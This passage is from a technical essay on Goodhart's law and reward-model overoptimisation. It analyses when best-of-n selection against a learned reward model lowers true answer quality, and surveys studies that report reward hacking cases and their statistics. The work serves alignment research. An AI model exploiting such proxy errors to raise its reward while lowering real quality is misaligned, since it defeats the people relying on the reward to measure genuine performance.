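In the full family, the error's tail probability is (η/x)^(b−1) for x ≥ η, where η sets the scale and a larger b means a lighter tail. The expected true value of items above a high threshold t and the share of items above it are both close to (η/t)^(b−1), so both fall faster as t rises when the tail is lighter. A company that keeps the top 1 percent therefore gets an expected true value of roughly 0.01 whatever b is. Majka and El-Mhamdi present the faster fall in expected true value as a case in which lighter tails make Goodhart's law worse, but in this family a lighter tail mainly means that a given threshold selects more strictly.

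### Is independent error the right model?

The main objection to assuming independent error is that a proxy may fail under strong selection. People adopt a proxy because it tracks the true value in familiar cases. Strong selection picks the highest score wherever it occurs, which may be among unfamiliar cases where whatever tied the score to the true value no longer holds. On this view, the error is small in the cases people have checked and large in the cases selected, so it does not behave like independent noise.

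Suppose the company stops weighing harvests and scores its varieties by how green they look in satellite photographs. Greenness G is standard normal. Up to G = 2, a greener variety yields more, point for point. Beyond that, the plant makes leaf instead of grain, and each extra point of greenness costs a point of yield:

V = G if G ≤ 2

V = 4 − G if G > 2

The score is G, so the error is zero for almost 98 percent of varieties, and the correlation between score and yield is 0.99. Yet the expected true value peaks at a score of 2, drops below average at about 4 and keeps falling without limit. This example has no measurement noise, so repeating the trial or buying a better camera would not change these results.

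Writing a score as V + X assumes nothing about the world, because one can always define X as the score minus V, as this example does. The model's substantive assumption is that X is independent of V. Manheim and Garrabrant classify failures like the greenness score as extremal Goodhart, which they separate from regressional Goodhart.

The appendix to *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* addresses the narrower question of when regressional Goodhart leads to failure. Independence is a natural assumption there, because the question is how much harm an error can do when it is unrelated to the true value. A heavy-tailed error can undo all the gain from selection, and this result is more striking because it doesn't rely on any conflict between the error and the true value. But independent error never brings the average true value of the selected items below E[V], so the model cannot represent selection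 that does active harm.

Independence may be a reasonable rough approximation if the features that raise an item's score for no good reason differ from those that make it good, since the two sets may vary separately. For example, a confident tone in a research proposal might impress a reviewer without making the plan any better or worse. Independence is least plausible when both sets of features depend on the same limited resources, so that increasing one reduces the other. Kwa and colleagues cite work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) on limited resources as a reason to expect such trade-offs under extreme optimisation. By the rule for g, a trade-off reverses the ranking only if error falls by more than one point for each point of true value gained, that is, if the same resources would raise the score more through error than through true value.

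Kwa and colleagues write that independence seems to fail in practice and that the obvious ways to weaken it lead to false statements, as their counterexample illustrates. The objection therefore weakens the theory's reassurances more than its warning. Heavy-tailed errors remain dangerous under many kinds of dependence, but a light tail or a log-concave density gives no protection unless one also knows how the error varies with V.

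### Limits that hold under any dependence

The earlier argument about an error with an upper limit did not rely on independence. If the error has an upper limit and the scores do not, the expected true value grows without limit as the threshold rises, however X depends on V, though it may dip along the way. The error in the greenness score has no upper limit, because it grows with the score.

Limiting the KL divergence gives a different kind of protection. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V has a light tail and the new distribution has a small divergence from the old one, the expected true value cannot rise much. The proof does not mention the error, so it needs no independence, and applying it to −V limits the fall in the same way when the lower tail is light too. For standard normal V, the expected true value can move by at most

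√(2 · KL)

in either direction. The pigeons stay well within this limit. Tilting by their score with strength λ lowers the expected true value by 0.6λ at a divergence of 0.9λ², which is about 45 percent of the largest possible fall. At a divergence of 0.02, the expected true value cannot change by more than 0.2, so a strict limit on the divergence keeps the harm small, but it keeps the gain equally small.

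## Do the errors of learned reward models meet the conditions?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one, so that better answers tend to get higher numbers. In the setting considered here, a language model writes random answers to one fixed prompt. The true value V of an answer is its actual quality, the score U is the reward model's number, and the error X is U − V.

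Some reward models clearly fail the conditions of Efron's theorem, because their errors depend on the true value. For most others, the data so far don't show whether the conditions hold.

### Only the ranking matters

Doubling every score or taking its logarithm doesn't change which response best-of-n picks. The theorem therefore applies to best-of-n if some increasing rescaling of the score equals the true value V plus an independent log-concave error. One can also rescale V, because the theorem covers every nondecreasing function of V.

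Suppose, for example, that the true value V is positive and the score is U = V · e^Z, where Z is normal and independent of V. The error U − V = V(e^Z − 1) fails both conditions, because it has a heavy tail and varies more when V is large. But log U = log V + Z, and Z is independent of V and has a log-concave density. The expected true value therefore never falls as the score rises.

Rescaling cannot help if m(s) decreases anywhere, because it leaves the answers in the same order. The argument also does not carry over to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because the best policy there weights each answer by exp(U/β), so the size of the score matters as well as its rank.

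Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the best-of-n result in terms of ranks alone. Let Q(u) be the expected true value of answers whose score is at quantile u. All n draws fall below quantile u with probability u^n, so

E[V of the winner] = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n u^(n−1) du

With n = 64, the highest-scoring answer comes from the top 1 percent of the score distribution 47 percent of the time. A reward model can therefore rank typical answers well and still lead best-of-n sampling to pick poor answers.

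### The tails of reward-model scores

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens that the chat model Llama 7B-chat had generated.

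They plotted the sorted scores against the values expected from a normal distribution, and the upper scores against those expected from an exponential one. The Pythia scores on random tokens and the Starling scores on Llama's text both looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to interpret: their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, and one outlier in the exponential plot could indicate a heavy tail.

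The Hill estimator gives a numerical check. It divides each of the largest scores by a cutoff just below them and averages the logarithms of these ratios. If the tail probability falls like x^(−α), the average settles near 1/α as the cutoff rises. For Llama's text it never settled, so it gave no sign of a heavy tail. For random tokens it was about 0.20 at high cutoffs, which would mean α = 5, but it fluctuated at lower ones, and Kwa and colleagues consider it consistent with a light tail. (The estimator also has a weakness here. Adding a constant to every score changes the ratios, and the zero point of a reward score is arbitrary.)

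Random samples rarely include extreme scores, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for them with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, which repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. The best sequence it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own text, but Llama's probability of generating that sequence is only about e^(−1340). A policy that produced it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama and would raise the average score by only about 0.02. If the scores were normally distributed, tilting at the same divergence would raise the average by about five standard deviations. The search therefore found no way to reach enormous scores at a small KL divergence, although it covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

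These experiments measured the score, not the error. If V and X are independent, a light tail in the score does imply a light tail in the error. For any constant c,

P(U > t) ≥ P(V > −c) · P(X > t + c)

so the error's tail can't be much heavier than the score's. But if they are dependent, huge errors could occur mainly on terrible answers and partly cancel in the sum. The inference therefore relies on independence.

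An error can be light-tailed and independent without being log-concave, like the earlier gamma error with shape 1/2. A sample of 16,000 also can't reveal much about rarer events. If one answer in 100,000 triggered a huge error, a sample of that size would contain no such answers about 85 percent of the time.

### A true value that rises and then falls

If the expected true value of the best-of-n winner falls as n grows, the theorem implies that the error depends on V, or is not log-concave, or both. If the average over many prompts falls, the expected true value must fall for at least one prompt, so the same conclusion applies to that prompt.

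*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports such falls. Because human labels are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters generated the answers, and they selected the one with the highest proxy score. The gold model's score served as V.

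As n grew, the gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence between best-of-n and the original model, the curves fit

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where R is the gain in gold score and α and β depend on the proxy. The authors chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and then checked it in a new experiment with n up to 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so their curves bent down less.

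The formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak is at n = 100, the whole gain disappears at about n = 5 million. But in the fully normal model, the expected true value keeps growing roughly in proportion to d.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton assumed that V is normal and that the error is either normal or confined to a narrow range. Because their curves fell, they concluded that either a different error distribution or another kind of Goodhart effect must explain the falls. Efron's theorem strengthens this argument because it rules out every independent log-concave error as the cause, whatever the distribution of V.

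The gold model may itself misjudge answers, which the paper lists among the limits of its setup. This doesn't affect the reverse argument, which applies to any quantity used as V. But the curves measure agreement with the gold model, and curves for human judgement could differ.

Kwa and colleagues attribute these falls to dependence, since the reward models they examined had light-tailed scores. They also mention that OpenAI's models might have heavier tails than the open ones. A third explanation is an independent error whose distribution is light-tailed but not log-concave, which can also make the winner's expected true value fall. A curve that falls from its peak but stays above its starting point fits all three.

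A curve that falls below its starting point, E[V], is more informative. If the error were independent of the true value, the winner's expected true value would never fall below E[V]. The error behind such a curve must therefore depend on the true value, and no rescaling of the score can make it independent.

### Best-of-n studies from 2025 and 2026

Khalaf and colleagues repeated the gold-model design with proxies of 44 million parameters. Their gold model was AlpacaRM, an existing model trained on human preferences, and they scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs the gold score rose and then fell, while in others the proxy's scores matched the gold model's so poorly that any selection lowered the gold score.

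They also state a theorem that for any bounded true value, the best-of-n curve turns at most once. This is too strong. Suppose V is 1 for answers between the 50th and 70th percentiles of the score and for the top 0.1 percent, and 0 for all others. The winner's expected true value is 0.20 for n = 1, 0.24 for n = 2, 0.02 for n = 20 and 0.63 for n = 1,000, so the curve turns twice. Gui and colleagues prove a correct version, in which the best-of-n curve has at most as many turns as Q. A developer who sees the curve start to fall therefore can't be sure it will keep falling, unless Q has only one peak.

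Researchers don't need a gold model for tasks with checkable answers, because V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, first rises and then falls as n increases under ordinary best-of-n.

Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each prompt. For each of the 65 combinations, they compared the accuracy of the four top-scoring answers with the average accuracy. The top four were less accurate than average in six combinations, all of them on MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks. Apart from sampling noise, error that is independent of the true value can't make the top-scoring answers worse than average. In four of the six combinations, reducing n gave a gain that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

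For three of those four models, accuracy was highest without selection. The highest-scoring of 32 answers was correct less often than a random answer, by 17.1 percentage points with InternLM2-7B, 16.5 points with Starling-7B and 7.6 points with Nemotron-340B. Kwa and colleagues had found roughly normal scores for a Starling model of the same size, so a light tail in the score did not guarantee safe selection. The fourth model, Eurus-RM-7B, did best at n = 2 and lost 5.9 points by n = 32.

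The input format can matter as much as the choice of reward model. Gui and colleagues also scored 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems with the Tulu-3 8B reward model. They found no clear fall in accuracy when the model received both the question and the answer. When it received only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6.0 points lower at n = 256. But when they masked the question and kept the usual chat layout, the fall was only 0.8 points, which is within the noise. The unfamiliar layout may therefore have caused much of the 6.0-point fall.

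The largest of these studies, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026), used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. For four of the reward models, the table shows the percentage of winners that were correct, first over all cases and then over the cases that Yano and colleagues class as reward hacking.

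| Reward model | All cases, n = 32 | All cases, n = 8,192 | Hacking cases, n = 32 | Hacking cases, n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6 | 37.3 | 15.8 | 3.7 |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 33.1 | 37.5 | 25.2 | 17.9 |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 33.5 | 39.5 | 15.7 | 4.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B RM-RB2 | 31.5 | 34.3 | 19.0 | 5.7 |

Overall accuracy rises with n for each reward model, while accuracy on the hacking cases falls sharply. The size of that fall is easy to overinterpret. At n = 8,192, the sample usually includes the highest-scoring answer in the whole pool of 10,000, so the result for each problem depends heavily on whether that answer is correct. Grouping the problems where accuracy fell therefore mostly selects problems whose highest-scoring answer is wrong.

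Yano and colleagues also found that correct answers have higher scores on average, but that the scores of wrong answers usually vary more. This was so in 16 of the 18 combinations of reward model and dataset for which they list variances. If both groups' scores are normal, the wrong answers eventually win, because the wider distribution supplies nearly all the extreme scores. Write μ_c and σ_c for the mean and standard deviation of the correct answers' scores, and μ_w and σ_w for those of the wrong ones. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one at about

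n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

For example, Skywork Qwen3-8B's scores for GSM8K answers by the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a mean of 6.4 and a variance of 2.2 for correct answers, and a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 7.5 for wrong ones. With these values, the formula gives n* ≈ 125.

Because the variances are unequal, the raw error depends on V, but rescaling the score might still remove this dependence. Suppose that the score can't exceed 11 and that its distance from 11 is lognormal in both groups. With the right parameters, this model reproduces all four means and variances above. It also gives both groups a skewness of −1.0, close to the −1.2 and −0.89 that Yano and colleagues report. In this model, −log(11 − U) is normal with the same variance in both groups, so the theorem applies and accuracy never falls. With the same means and variances, then, accuracy could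 fall after about 125 draws or never fall, depending on the shape of the upper tails.

Yano and colleagues also fitted standard distributions to each group's scores, using the small model Pythia-12B's answers to competition mathematics problems. For Skywork Qwen3-1.7B, the normal distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test for 45 percent of the correct groups and 23 percent of the wrong ones. The skew-normal, which is also log-concave, passed for 65 and 43 percent. The heavy-tailed Student's t did about as well as the normal. So log-concave shapes describe many of these scores reasonably well, but the theorem also requires both groups to have the same shape after some rescaling.

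*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) bounds the expected score of the best-of-n winner, not its expected true value. For scores whose tail falls like exp(−x^θ), the bound grows like (log n)^(1/θ), and the paper concludes that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart. But if θ is below 1 and the tail comes from an independent error, the winner's expected true value can still return to E[V] while its score grows slowly.

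### Testing the errors directly

Several statistical tests check whether a sample comes from a log-concave density. An's tests, as Dunn and colleagues describe them, check one-dimensional, nonnegative data for consequences of log-concavity, such as a hazard rate that never falls. A density that fails a check is not log-concave, but some densities that are not log-concave can still pass. The reflected Pareto distribution, for example, would pass the hazard-rate check.

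Later tests use the whole density. One log-concave density makes the observed data most likely, and a computer can find it without a smoothing parameter. *Questioning Normality* (2025) describes a test by Cule, Samworth and Stewart that rejects log-concavity if this best fit lies too far from the data. Hazelton's test smooths the data until the estimated density becomes log-concave, and rejects if this takes too much smoothing. *Smoothed log-concave maximum likelihood estimation with applications* (2011) reports simulations in which a newer test based on the best log-concave fit had considerably more power than Hazelton's. For one-dimensional data, *Likelihood-based Spacings Goodness-of-Fit Statistics for Univariate Shape-constrained Densities* (2022) offers a likelihood-ratio test whose large-sample distribution under log-concavity doesn't depend on the unknown density.

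Dunn and colleagues' test limits false alarms at every sample size, and *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025) calls it the first valid test of log-concavity. It splits the data in two. On one half, one fits any density g, without requiring log-concavity. On the other half, one finds the best log-concave fit f̂ and computes

T = ∏ g(x_i) / ∏ f̂(x_i)

over the points of that half. If the true density f is log-concave, f̂ fits these points at least as well as f does, so T is at most ∏ g(x_i)/f(x_i). That ratio has an expected value of at most 1, so T reaches 20 with a probability of at most 5 percent. One therefore rejects log-concavity when T is 20 or more. *A Sequential Test for Log-Concavity* (2023) extends the approach to data that arrive one point at a time.

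Applying any of these tests to a reward model requires knowing its errors, and therefore the true value of each answer, which is available for tasks whose answers can be checked. The scores of wrong answers are then the errors at V = 0, and one can test them for log-concavity and compare their shape with that of the correct answers' scores. Gui and colleagues suggest plotting the logarithm of the share of wrong answers that score above s. The curve never becomes less steep if the errors are log-concave, but it flattens out if they have a heavy tail.

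A simpler check for such tasks uses only the ranks of the scores. The ROC curve plots the share of correct answers scoring above a threshold against the share of wrong answers scoring above it, as the threshold drops. Its slope at a score s is the density of correct answers there divided by the density of wrong ones, so m(s) never falls as s rises exactly when the slope never rises as the threshold drops. Unlike a test on the raw errors, this check gives the same result under every increasing rescaling of the scores.

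For open-ended answers, V has to be estimated from human judges' ratings, which contain errors. Subtracting a rating from the score therefore gives a difference that combines the reward model's error with the judge's. If the judges' errors are roughly normal, they can smooth out a second bump in the reward model's errors and make the distribution of this difference look log-concave. They can also create a false dependence between value and error, because an answer that a judge overrates gets both a higher rating and a lower apparent error. Several independent ratings of each answer would reduce both problems.

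The number of labelled answers limits what any check can show. Gui and colleagues prove that if two reward models have the same Q except in the top fraction δ of scores, their best-of-n results differ by at most nδ times the range of V. A fault confined to the top 1 in 10,000 scores therefore changes accuracy by at most 0.32 percentage points at n = 32, but could ruin selection at n = 10,000. In their simulations with Student's t errors, the winner's expected true value began to fall by n = 512 when the errors had 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at n = 512, though in theory it must eventually fall.
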